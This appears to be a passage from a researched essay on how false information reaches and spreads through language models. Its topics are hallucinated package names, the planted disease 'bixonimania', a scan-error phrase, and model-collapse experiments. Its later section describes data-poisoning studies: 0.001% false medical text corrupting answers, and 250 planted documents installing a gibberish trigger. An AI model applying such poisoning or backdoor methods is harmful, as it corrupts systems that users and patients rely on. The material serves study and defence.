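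Registration of invented package names seems to be rare so far. Churilov checked 2,282 invented names in November 2026 and found that people had registered 25 of them, about 1%, in roughly six months. At least one of the new packages contained malware, which npm removed, and two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the other 22. The packages' creators may have thought of the names without a model, since the names that models invent tend to be obvious.

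The list of names that all five models invent was public by mistake from 30 April until November, which let Churilov test whether publicity attracts registrations. In the main comparison, none of 87 published names were registered, compared with two of 101 similar unpublished names. With groups this small, the test could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to more than 10%.

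The software in *Names Can Hurt* (2026) flagged 179 package recommendations as hallucinated, and about half of the names already existed on PyPI. The paper attributes this to squatters and low-quality lookalikes, but the software flagged those names because their registry information looked suspicious. They include common short names for well-known packages, such as "skimage", and one name that belongs to a Mozilla project. The figure therefore doesn't show how often people register names because models invented them.

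### What registries can block

PyPI prohibits certain names and treats names that differ only in capitalisation or punctuation as the same. Churilov sent PyPI's security team more than 100 names that all five models had invented, and the team replied that its rules left 41 of them open to registration. When npm removes a malicious package, it can leave a placeholder so that nobody else can take the name. It also lets organisations own a prefix that outsiders cannot publish under.

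Blocking package names in advance is practical only for those that models invent repeatedly. After Churilov's corrections, all five models had just 104 invented names in common, a manageable list. But together they invented more than 2,000, and other models will invent different ones. Blocking thousands of plausible names would also keep honest developers from using them.

*PackMonitor* (2026) proposes that model developers check package names against a registry while the model is writing, so that an invented name never reaches the user. But if somebody has already registered the invented name, the check will accept it, just as a citation checker may accept a nonexistent paper that Google Scholar lists.

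### Correction and later models

A package registry is much easier to correct than a court record. The installation command normally fetches the package from the registry each time, so removing a package stops almost all new downloads, though it does not help people who have already installed it. After a court withdraws an order, people can still read and quote existing copies without going back to the court.

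Models can still recommend a package after a registry removes it. At least 23 of the names suggested by the models Churilov tested had belonged to malicious packages that registries later removed, nearly all before the test. The models may have learned these names from the registries or from pages that mentioned them. That would be a closed loop only if an earlier model had invented the names, and Churilov has no evidence of that.

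The names that all five models invent aren't evidence that the models learned from a registry either, since the packages did not exist. Churilov suggests that the models may have picked up informal names from the same tutorials or may extend the same naming habits. A better test would be whether future models recommend the 25 newly registered names more often than similar unregistered ones. If they do, the registry entries are probably the reason.

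It is equally unproven that models learn invented cases from court records. Developers do train models on court decisions, and the Pile included a large collection of them from the Free Law Project, a nonprofit that publishes court records. But Varghese would be a poor test, because almost everyone who writes about it calls it fake, and a model would probably learn that too. A better test would be an invented case with an unusual name, cited in a court order that went unchallenged for years.

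## An invented disease and a nonsense phrase traced into chatbots

Two false terms are a better test of whether models learn from false records than the Varghese case is. "Bixonimania" is an eye disease that a researcher in Sweden made up in 2024, and "vegetative electron microscopy" is a laboratory technique that doesn't exist. Both terms have appeared in the output of well-known language models.

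A person invented the disease on purpose, and the phrase probably came from a badly scanned page and, separately, from a mistranslation. Because neither term began as a chatbot's error, these cases can't show AI errors returning as training data, but they can show whether and how a false record reaches a model.

### Why a unique false term works as a tracer

A false term that exists in only one place can be traced, because a chatbot that repeats it probably took it from there. A correct fact, such as the boiling point of water, appears on countless pages, and nobody can tell which of them a chatbot's answer came from. A common mistake is almost as hard to trace, because many people make it independently. Some mapmakers have drawn nonexistent streets to detect copying, since a rival's map with the same street is almost certainly a copy.

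How much a match proves depends on how likely the model was to produce the term without having encountered it:

odds after the match = odds before × P(term | encountered) / P(term | not encountered)

The title of the phantom paper "Education governance and datafication" is a predictable mix of real keywords. In an example with invented numbers, a model gives this title in 2% of relevant answers if it has encountered it and in 1% if it hasn't. Finding the title in an answer then only doubles the odds that the model had encountered it. If the model would produce "bixonimania" in 2% of answers after encountering the word but only once in a million answers otherwise, finding it would multiply the odds by 20,000.

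Even a match this strong doesn't show how the term reached the model, which may have learned it in training, found it through a web search, or taken it from the user's question. To test whether it came from training, a tester has to switch off web search, check the age of the training data, and leave the term out of the question.

### Planting a disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, teaches students how language models work, including their reliance on Common Crawl. She says in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that few of her students understood where a model's information comes from. She wanted an example that left "breadcrumbs" through the whole system, so she and her team invented a condition in which blue light from screens turns the eyelids pink.

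Genetic Literacy Project's *Bixonimania* (2026), an excerpt from a report in *Nature*, dates the disease to 15 March 2024, when two blog posts about it appeared on Medium. The team that invented the disease then uploaded two fake studies to the free preprint server Preprints.org. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) appeared on 26 April and a supposed clinical trial, also titled *Bixonimania* (2024), on 6 May.

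The team filled both with signs that they were fake. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* explains that the lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, has an AI-generated photograph, a post at a nonexistent university, and a name that means "lying loser". The trial's participants include "fifty made-up individuals", and its funding is credited to the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in advanced trickery". Another acknowledgement thanks a professor at Starfleet Academy.

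An expert could have recognised the trial as fake from its abstract. It reports stronger effects in people with "Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z", but the Fitzpatrick scale runs from I to VI. It also defines blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is the range from green to red.

The trial contains ghost references too. Three of its nine references have "bixonimania" in their titles, and two of those are dated 2023, before the word existed. If other papers copied these references, Google Scholar could list additional, nonexistent studies of the disease.

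### Learned or looked up?

Chatbots were describing the disease as real within a month. According to Smithsonian magazine's summary of the *Nature* report, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" in April 2024. Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Perplexity also described it that month.

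| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 March 2024 | Two blog posts introduce the disease |
| 13 April 2024 | Earliest dated chatbot answers |
| 15 April 2024 | The team submits its first preprint |
| 26 April 2024 | Preprints.org posts it |
| 27 April 2024 | Perplexity describes the disease |
| 6 May 2024 | Preprints.org posts the fake trial |
| 27 November 2024 | The medical journal *Cureus* publishes a paper that cites the trial |
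| 30 March 2026 | *Cureus* retracts that paper |
| 7 April 2026 | *Nature* publishes its report |
| 10 April 2026 | Preprints.org withdraws both preprints |

The dates suggest that the chatbots retrieved the blog posts from the web rather than learning them in training. The earliest answers came only 29 days after the posts, which is plenty of time for a web search to find them but normally too little to train and release a model. Osmanovic Thunström describes the experiment largely as a lesson about training data, though she also mentions that chatbots now take in live information from the internet.

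The earliest answers also came two days before the team submitted anything to Preprints.org. If these chatbots had a source, it was probably the blog posts, so the fake studies' scholarly appearance can't explain why the chatbots accepted the disease as real. Perplexity answered a day after the first preprint went online and could have drawn on it.

Some chatbots may have answered without drawing on a source. A model could have made up everything Copilot said about the disease once a user asked about "bixonimania" by name. If it did, the answer was an induced hallucination, as when a user names a nonexistent software package and a model explains how to use it. Gemini's mention of blue light is better evidence that it had found the blog posts, unless the question supplied that detail.

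Questions that describe only symptoms avoid this problem. When Osmanovic Thunström tried them, the chatbots first suggested ordinary explanations such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she ruled these out and mentioned long hours at a screen and blue-light glasses. A model could hardly have produced that word without having encountered it. The result also suggests that few people with sore eyes would have received the false diagnosis by accident.

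Later models may have learned the term in training, since the blog posts and preprints stayed online for about two years. Scientific American and Smithsonian magazine write that chatbots might still have suggested the disease in 2025. Neither describes a test with web search switched off, so the chatbots could also have found the disease by searching the web.

After *Nature* published its report, several chatbots began to give corrected answers. These may come from web searches, which now bring up articles about the hoax, so they don't show that newer models are better at recognizing fake diseases. The publicity has also made bixonimania unsuitable as a tracer for future models, whose training data will probably identify it as fake. A tester could still ask models whose training data end between mid-2024 and March 2026 only about the symptoms, and compare their answers with those of models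 trained on older data.

### The paper in *Cureus*

A peer-reviewed paper, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), also cites the fake trial. It covers 250 patients in India with dark circles under their eyes (periorbital melanosis, or POM). Patients with severe dark circles averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 hours for those with mild ones. The paper cites the trial while discussing this link, and describes bixonimania as "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure."

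Nobody has established how the reference got into the paper. Reuther (2026), in *Fake Diseases and Fake Papers*, suspects that some researchers use AI to find references and never read them. Whoever added it could equally have found the preprint through an ordinary search and read only its title and abstract, as people did long before chatbots. In either case, the paper passed peer review with a reference whose title includes "an r-BS design".

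Osmanovic Thunström believes that the citation made language models more likely to treat the disease as real, because it came from a peer-reviewed journal. This is plausible, particularly for chatbots that search the web, but she doesn't compare answers from before and after November 2024.

The citation may matter more for training, because PubMed Central, which developers have used as a source of training text, holds a copy of the paper. The sentence about bixonimania stood uncorrected for 16 months, long enough for many developers to collect it. To remove it from their copies, they would have to check for retractions and delete or mark the affected papers.

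### Was it right to plant false medicine?

An obvious objection to the experiment is that the team contaminated the medical literature to show that others could. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a database of AI incidents. Its AI-generated entry, *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease*, classes the case as an incident because the chatbots' answers could cause anxiety or lead people to take the wrong action. The entry doesn't identify anyone who was harmed.

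Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that the team consulted physicians and patients to make the experiment as harmless as possible. The choice of disease helped, since pink eyelids are rarely dangerous and the chatbots suggested real conditions first. She argues that others could use the same method maliciously. In the excerpt that Genetic Literacy Project published, the research-integrity investigator Elisabeth Bik notes that researchers have already created fake books and papers to raise their citation counts on Google Scholar.

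The decision to leave the preprints up for so long is harder to defend. Reuther asks whether they should have stayed online at all. If the team had withdrawn them by the end of summer 2024, after recording the chatbots' answers, the reference in *Cureus* might never have appeared. But a short experiment could have tested only retrieval, because testing training requires a false page to stay online long enough for developers to collect it. A page about a made-up beetle could have tested training with less risk, though it would have revealed less about how chatbots handle medical claims.

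### A phrase with two origins

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" became a tracer by accident. It is meaningless, although electron microscopy is a real technique and biologists call a bacterial cell "vegetative" when it is growing rather than dormant as a spore. A Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a published paper and reported it in November 2022 on PubPeer, a website where scientists discuss papers. The chemist also told Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates research fraud.

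Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that Magazinov found a likely source in a 1959 article printed in two columns. "Vegetative" appears in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, so a program that read straight across the page would join them. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces the error to scans of two 1950s papers in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*.

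The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" seems to have arisen a second time through translation. In Farsi, the words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a common laboratory technique. Two Iranian papers used the phrase in English captions and abstracts in 2017 and 2019. The publisher MDPI later corrected it to "scanning electron microscopy" in another paper, which supports this explanation.

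These two origins make the phrase a weaker tracer than bixonimania. It may have entered a paper through a chatbot, a translator or copying from an earlier paper. By April 2025 it appeared in 22 papers on Google Scholar. Snoswell and colleagues note that it became more common in the 2020s, which would fit the spread of language models. But most of the papers that Magazinov first found had authors from Iran, which fits the translation error just as well, and copying could have spread the phrase to more papers.

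Fraud investigators call an odd phrase like this a fingerprint, because it can reveal papers from the same paper mill, a business that sells fake research. The 2022 paper the chemist spotted matched a Telegram advertisement offering authorship for sale. Springer Nature retracted it in 2024, citing problems that included compromised peer review, irrelevant references and nonstandard phrases. The Problematic Paper Screener, a program developed by Guillaume Cabanac, now searches 130 million articles for the phrase every week. A match is a good reason to examine a paper but doesn't prove that a model wrote it.

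When the phrase appeared in a 2024 paper, Elsevier at first defended it. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the journal's editor considered it short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". But the material examined was cellulose made by bacteria, which isn't a vegetative structure in any ordinary sense. Elsevier later issued a correction.

### Which models complete the phrase

Snoswell and colleagues at Queensland University of Technology tested whether models had learned the phrase by giving each one a passage from the 1950s papers and checking whether it continued with "vegetative electron microscopy" or something sensible. The older models GPT-2 and BERT did not produce the phrase, but GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, consistently did. For a version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely completions all contained the phrase and were 2.2 times as likely as the next alternative.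 The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

The team concluded that the phrase most likely reached the models through Common Crawl, which OpenAI had disclosed using for GPT-3. GPT-2 was instead trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and BERT on books and Wikipedia. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* points out that the comparison depended on OpenAI's disclosure, and many developers no longer describe their training data in such detail.

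The difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3 may not be due only to their training data, because GPT-3 also has more than 100 times as many weights, and larger models remember more rare text. GPT-2 might not have learned the phrase even if its training data had contained it. A fairer comparison would use two models of the same size, one trained with the scanned papers and one without.

The change between models also shows only when a developer's training data, or a model's capacity to memorize them, changed enough for the phrase to appear. The faulty scans could have been online for years before that, so the result doesn't date the error's arrival on the web, although Witzenberger told Freethink that the change shows roughly "when this must have happened".

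Even so, this is much better evidence of learning than anything from the bixonimania experiment. The models completed a passage from an obscure old article with an error that a person reading the printed page wouldn't make. It also bears on Tay's doubt that a model could learn a phantom reference from a few dozen occurrences. An error from two scanned papers was apparently enough, though the number of copies in Common Crawl is unknown. (Experiments that control the number of false documents can test this more directly.)

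The test prompted the models with text from the papers that contained the error, so they may have reproduced passages memorised from the faulty scans. The test doesn't show that a chatbot asked to describe a laboratory method would write "vegetative" instead of "scanning". Researchers could test that by giving a model the beginning of an ordinary methods section and measuring how likely it is to continue with the phrase.

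Magazinov suggested that a model picked up the phrase and produced it in new text, which fraudulent authors then copied. Freethink writes that the Queensland team has "seemingly proven" this theory, but the team has good evidence only for the first step. No author is known to have admitted that a chatbot supplied the phrase, and of the 22 papers, those from 2017 and 2019 are too early for GPT-3 to have influenced them.

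GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 are well out of date, so their results are weak evidence about current models. A new test would also be harder to interpret, because many pages now explain that the phrase is nonsense. A model might be able to identify it as nonsense but still complete the old passage with it, because that is how the scanned text continues.

### Removing the source

Preprints.org replaced the two bixonimania preprints with withdrawal notices that cite "fabricated and non-authentic content." The notice for the trial by "Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep" keeps its title and listed authors, so a search can still find the record, now marked as withdrawn. This should help chatbots that look up the disease, but its effect cannot be separated from that of the *Nature* report, because the withdrawals came only three days after it. Neither the withdrawals nor the retraction in *Cureus* can change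 a model already trained on the original pages.

Nobody has tried to remove the source of "vegetative electron microscopy", and deleting it would make little sense because the 1950s papers are genuine. A library could correct the scanned text, which would help future models if developers collected the new version. Developers could instead filter out pages containing the phrase, but Snoswell and colleagues note that a simple keyword filter would also remove articles explaining the error, including their own. Publishers have corrected or retracted a few papers that use the phrase, but those changes don't affect the scans.

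The bixonimania hoax has produced a new false record. Lenz, a fact-checking website that uses AI, rated the story "mostly true" based on a supposed arXiv paper from August 2024. According to Lenz, the researchers behind it wrote the fake studies with GPT-4o and posted them on arXiv and medRxiv. The fake studies were actually on Preprints.org, and a search of arXiv for the supposed paper's title finds nothing, so a model probably invented the paper.

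Lenz's version could itself serve as a tracer, because it names an "Alex Taylor" among the leaders of the study. If a later model produced that name with web search switched off, that would be good evidence that it had been trained on the page. The mention of arXiv and medRxiv would be weaker evidence, since they are the best-known places for such papers and any model might produce them. Unlike the disease and the microscopy phrase, this error probably began with a model.

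## Experiments that train models on model output

Snoswell and colleagues had to infer how "vegetative electron microscopy" reached GPT-3 because nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly which pages the model was trained on. Researchers who train their own models know what is in the training text because they choose it. Most of their experiments study model collapse, the gradual decline of models trained on earlier models' output. Fewer test whether a model learns specific false statements. Evidence for one problem isn't evidence for the other, because a model can lose rare words without learning any particular falsehood, and it can learn a falsehood while its general ability stays the same.

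### A bell curve that narrows

The simplest case uses only a bell curve, or normal distribution. Each round draws *n* numbers from the current curve, calculates their mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean), and uses those two figures to define a new curve. The next round discards the old numbers and repeats these steps with the new curve.

The curve tends to narrow because each round measures the spread around the sample's own mean, *x̄*, and not around the true mean, *μ*. The numbers lie slightly closer to their own mean:

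Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² = Σ(*x* − *μ*)² − *n*(*x̄* − *μ*)²

If the true variance is *σ*², the first term on the right averages *nσ*². The other term averages *σ*², because the mean of *n* numbers has a variance of *σ*²/*n*. That leaves (*n* − 1)*σ*², and dividing by *n* gives

expected new variance = *σ*²(1 − 1/*n*)

Each round multiplies the expected variance by the same factor. With *n* = 100 numbers in each round, it falls by 1% a round, and about 37% remains after 100 rounds (0.99¹⁰⁰). With 10,000 numbers in each round, about 99% would remain after the same 100 rounds.

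Statisticians often divide by *n* − 1 instead, which keeps the expected variance constant. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the variance still shrinks towards zero with probability 1. For example, if a quantity grows or falls by half each round with equal probability, its average never changes, but one rise and one fall leave only 75% of it. Similarly, a few runs of the bell-curve experiment end with a very large variance, which keeps the average up, while the variance shrinks in most of the others. With *n* = 100, a typical run has about 36% of its original variance left after 100 rounds.

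### Why rare facts disappear first

Language models can lose rare facts through sampling too. Suppose that a model reproduces the frequencies in its training text perfectly, and that the next model trains on a sample of its output as large as the original corpus. A fact that makes up a share *π* of *n* statements is missing from the sample with probability

(1 − *π*)ⁿ

A fact that occurs 100 times in the corpus will almost certainly survive a round of sampling, but one that occurs once has a 37% chance of disappearing, whether the corpus contains a thousand statements or a trillion. That chance rises to about 73% over five rounds. Once the fact has disappeared, models that train only on later samples can't recover it.

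A birthday that occurs only once in the training data, an example from Kalai and colleagues, is this kind of fact. Many entries in reference databases are too, such as the function of one protein in one microbe.

### The 2024 experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested language models with OPT-125m, a small open model from Meta, pretrained on a large amount of text. They trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity from 115 to 34, meaning it predicted real text better. They then split the training text into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. The next model trained on these continuations and wrote its own for the model after it. Each generation started again from a pretrained model, and the team ran the sequence five times.

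When the team kept none of the original text, the models got worse at predicting real text. The paper gives the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean a rise from 20 to 28 or an increase of 20 to 28 points. *Position*, a critique of research on model collapse by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), describes the results in an earlier version of the paper as levelling off 12.5% to 50% above the first model's perplexity, which better fits a rise from 20 to 28. The loss was minor when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text.

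Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with church architecture, while the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits in different colours. Later models produced more text that the first model would have given a very high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. To test whether repeated phrases were causing the decline, the team penalised repetition, but this made the results worse.

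Part of the narrowing probably came from the team's use of beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so leaves out much of the variety a model can produce. The team also discarded each generation's training text before starting the next.

### Adding to the old data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared replacing the old data with adding to it. Their mathematical version uses a linear model, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of *d* inputs. Each round adds *T* examples, and the numbers to be predicted contain random noise with variance *σ*². The error of the first model is

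*E* = *σ*²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1)

If each round's synthetic data replace everything before them, every fit adds the same amount of error, and after *n* rounds the total is *nE*. If the data accumulate, the total is

*E*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

The fractions arise because the newest data make up 1/*i* of the collection by round *i*. Their noise therefore shifts the fitted weights by 1/*i* as much and the squared error by 1/*i*² as much. The sum of the 1/*i*² terms never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds follow.

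The team also considered training only on the latest model's output but producing more of it each round. In that case the error grows without limit, though slowly, roughly as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's:

| Round | Replace the data | Replace with ever more synthetic data | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
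| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The doubling in round 2 agrees with an older statistical result. As *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) describes, an estimate made from a fitted model's output generally has twice the variance of one made from the real data.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same difference in language models with 9 million to 125 million weights, which they trained from scratch on simple children's stories. Error rose when they replaced the stories with model-generated ones each round, but stayed level or fell when they added the new stories to the old ones, even though the models had no labels showing which stories were new. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so even the "real" data were synthetic. That doesn't affect the comparison, but it means the test provides little evidence about preserving the variety of human writing.

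The image results are less reassuring, as error in a test with photographs of faces still rose slowly when data accumulated. The generated faces kept major features such as gender but no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories, so rare details can be lost even when the average error is modest.

Accumulation also requires more training each round, which the formula leaves out. Round 100 trains on 100 times as much data as round 1. A developer could instead train on a fixed-size sample of the growing collection. Schaeffer and colleagues say that the error appears to stabilise in this case too, but in 2025 they knew of no proof. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) extends the theory of accumulation to many other statistical models. Under standard assumptions, these models avoid collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero, provided that each round has enough samples.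 The paper also constructs artificial cases that break those assumptions, in which the models collapse almost at once.

### Can 0.1% of synthetic data cause collapse?

Some theoretical results are much more pessimistic. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues that mixing in real data generally doesn't prevent collapse unless the synthetic share falls towards zero. It also finds that the harm is generally greater for larger models when the synthetic data differ substantially from the real data. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), the 2024 paper shows that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving.

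A simple average shows why a small share can matter without doing much damage. Suppose that the true average of some quantity is 10, and that synthetic data average 11. If 0.1% of the data are synthetic, the average of a very large mixed collection will be 10.001. Collecting more of the same mixture never removes the last 0.001, so progress does stop there. But few users would notice the error. (The paper's own models are more complicated, and a larger difference between the two kinds of data would produce a larger error.)

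This is compatible with the result of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who call a model collapsed only if its error keeps growing from round to round. Their limit still allows an error 64% higher than the first model's, which a stricter researcher could call collapse.

Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of "model collapse" in 28 papers. Some require error to grow without limit, some include any increase in error, and others concern lost variety, missing rare data or invented content. In one test, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then stopped rising. The researchers who ran the test called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited it as evidence that adding data prevents collapse.

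In the bell-curve theorem, Shumailov and colleagues prove both that the variance shrinks and that the fitted curve ends up, on average, arbitrarily far from the original. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this distance grows because the mean drifts a little at random each round, not because rare values are lost.

Schaeffer and colleagues object to the worst predictions mainly because old text stays available after a model is trained. Developers also train on more of it each time. Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens for its first Llama model and 15 trillion for its third. Even if developers did replace all the text each round, the number of rounds before a corpus shrank to a single repeated item would grow with the size of the corpus. For all public text, Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that this would take trillions of models.

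This is a good argument against total collapse, but it doesn't show that models will retain a fact that occurs only once. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that models will lose some rare data and say that nobody knows how much or how quickly. Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo co-wrote both this critique and the 2024 paper on accumulation, so they are partly endorsing their own earlier set-up as the realistic one. They are right that the web accumulates text, but in some small collections synthetic additions have far outnumbered the reliable entries, as with labels that software copied between enzymes.

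### Experiments from 2026

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, measured how much fresh human text it takes to stop the loss. Le began with a very simple language model that predicts each word from the two before it, and trained it on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* or Melville's *Moby-Dick*. Each generation trained on 30,000 words and punctuation marks, some from the book and the rest from the previous model. "Rare" words were those outside the book's 1,000 most frequent. These are the results after 12 generations:

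| Training text | Rare words left, Darwin | Rare words left, Melville | Perplexity, Darwin (first model = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All synthetic | 20% | 18% | 7.7 |
| 10% fresh | 49% | 47% | 2.8 |
| 30% fresh | 75% | 73% | 1.6 |
| 50% fresh | 86% | 87% | 1.3 |
| All past text kept | 100% | 100% | 1.3 |

Le then calculated how many rare words would disappear through random sampling alone. The calculation matched the experiments to within three percentage points, so almost all the loss in this simple model comes from sampling missing a word, which happens with probability (1 − *π*)ⁿ.

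Le also repeated the test with OPT-125m, but without beam search or human-written prompts. Over ten generations with no fresh text, perplexity rose from 47 to 102. The model kept 59% of the rare words, more than the 33% expected from sampling alone, probably because each generation restarted from Meta's original weights, which already encoded many of those words. With 10% fresh text, perplexity levelled off at 68, and with 50% at 52.

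Whether 10% is enough depends again on the definition. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) says that small, fixed shares of real data are not enough to stop collapse. In Le's experiments, 10% stopped the decline, but only after a good deal of damage. There is much less disagreement about training on synthetic data alone. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says this makes collapse inevitable. One exception is *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, a theoretical study in which successive learners can settle on a stable, well-structured set of data.

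Researchers also disagree about whether each model should start from its predecessor's weights. *SIGMA* (2026) describes this as the real-world practice, but Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no leading model trained this way. When Le used recent research abstracts with 30% fresh text, the extra error on rare words was about 1.7 times as large in models that inherited weights as in models that restarted from the original weights.

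All the language models in these experiments are tiny by current standards, so the results are better evidence of how text gets lost than of how much of it a leading model would lose.

### Following facts from one model to the next

A model can keep writing fluent sentences after it has lost the facts. *SynthSentry* (2026) calls this the "fluency-versus-facts divergence". To measure it, Le invented 2,000 people and assigned each a home in one of 50 cities. The training text mentioned 200 of these people very often and 1,000 only about once. For each generation of the model, part of the training text gave the current facts and the previous model wrote the rest.

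With 30% fresh text, models that restarted from the original weights named the right city for 19% of the people. Models trained entirely on fresh text named the right city for 55%. Models that inherited their predecessor's weights did best, at 65%, because training added new facts to those already stored in the weights.

Inherited weights became a drawback when people moved. When 40% of people changed city between generations, the inheriting models gave a former address for 21% of people and the restarting models for 8%. Models trained only on fresh text never did so for more than 3%. The inheriting models were still more accurate overall, but by a much smaller margin.

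Le describes the restarting models with a short formula. If a share *q* of the facts is known in one generation, the share known in the next is

*φ* + (1 − *φ*)*σ*(1 − *u*)*q*

Here *φ* is the chance that fresh text supplies a fact, *σ* is the chance that the previous model's text passes it on, and *u* is the chance that the fact has changed. (This *σ* is not the variance above.) With invented values of 0.1 for *φ* and 0.8 for *σ*, the share of facts the model gets right settles at about 36% if nothing changes and 24% if a fifth of the facts change each round. Le measured *φ* and *σ* in the world where nobody moved, then used them to predict accuracy in the changing one. For people mentioned a moderate number of times, the predictions were off by about two percentage points on average. The formula didn't work for the most-mentioned people or for models with inherited weights.

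Of these experiments, this one most resembles the cases of false database records. An outdated address is like a protein name that UniProt has withdrawn but that remains in another database's files. But the address was correct until circumstances changed. Many of the models' other answers were simply wrong, and the accuracy figures don't show whether later models gave the same wrong city as earlier ones.

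A direct test would insert one wrong city into the output of one generation of models and count how often later models name it. It would need a second chain of models without the planted error, because a model choosing among 50 cities will sometimes pick the same wrong one by chance. None of the experiments above tracks a fact invented by a model in this way.

### How much false text does a model need?

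Researchers studying deliberate data poisoning have tested specific false content more directly. In 2025 Alber, Yang and colleagues published a study of medical misinformation. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government summary, says that even a small amount of such misinformation can produce models that could endanger patients.

TechSpot reports that the New York University team altered copies of the Pile, a public training corpus. When planted false text made up 0.001% of the training data, more than 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information. TechSpot doesn't give an unaltered model's error rate for that test, so the planted text may not account for all of these errors. In tests with more false text, the models also gave more harmful answers about medical subjects the team had not targeted.

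The altered models scored about as well as normal ones on five standard medical tests, so the tests didn't reveal the damage. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that such tests can't be the main evidence that a medical model is safe. Changing the prompts and giving the models further training didn't solve the problem, but comparing their answers with a checked database of medical facts caught a high percentage of the misinformation.

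In a corpus of a trillion words, 0.001% is ten million words. The 43 citations to Williamson's phantom paper, at about 20 words each, total fewer than a thousand. The medical result therefore doesn't show that a model would learn a single false reference from so few mentions.

The number of planted documents may matter more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, giving the larger ones proportionally more ordinary text. Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, reports that 250 planted documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after a particular phrase. One hundred documents did not work reliably at any size.

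The attack required about the same number of documents for the smallest model as for the largest, although 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text and more than 20 times that share of the smallest model's. Davies and Gal (2025), who co-wrote the study, point out that this challenges the common assumption that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data.

The result also weakens Tay's argument that a phantom reference makes up too small a fraction of the training data for a model to learn it. Tay's conclusion could still be right, because 43 citations is well below the 100 documents that proved too few, and producing gibberish is a different task from remembering a title. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for models above 13 billion weights or for more complex behaviour.

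### Why accidental errors may behave differently

Accidental errors often vary, unlike planted documents, which consistently repeat the same information. Copies of the false reference "Education governance and datafication", for example, differ in their journals, years and page numbers. A model trained on ten versions of a false reference may learn only the title and authors, or nothing it can reproduce reliably.

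The gibberish experiment also had no competing evidence, because ordinary text doesn't teach a model what should follow an arbitrary trigger phrase. An accidental error about a real subject usually competes with correct statements. According to TechSpot, the Pile contained more than 14 million references to the 60 medical topics that Alber and colleagues studied. A false claim about a common drug would compete with far more contrary evidence than one about an obscure enzyme or an invented disease.

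The experimenters also put their documents straight into the training data, while an accidental error has to get through developers' filters, which remove duplicates and low-quality pages. Anthropic regards getting documents into the training data as the main obstacle for an attacker. But an accidental error in Wikipedia or a journal article is more likely to get in, because developers deliberately collect those sources.

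The audit by Zhao and colleagues showed that accidental errors can also be far more numerous than any planted set. Few hallucinated titles are likely to recur often enough to resemble the 250-document experiment, but together they could train a model to invent plausible references, a possibility neither poisoning study tested.

### Why developers still use synthetic data

Synthetic data can improve a model when something outside the model checks it. Programming is the clearest example, because software can run a program and test whether it works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes correct programs 60% of the time, and that 99% of the correct programs and 5% of the faulty ones pass the tests. About 97% of the programs that pass would be correct, and the next model can be trained on those alone.

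Checking also turns occasional successes into regular ones. A model that solves a hard problem 10% of the time has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. The developer keeps only the successful attempts, so the next model trains on solutions the previous one rarely produced.

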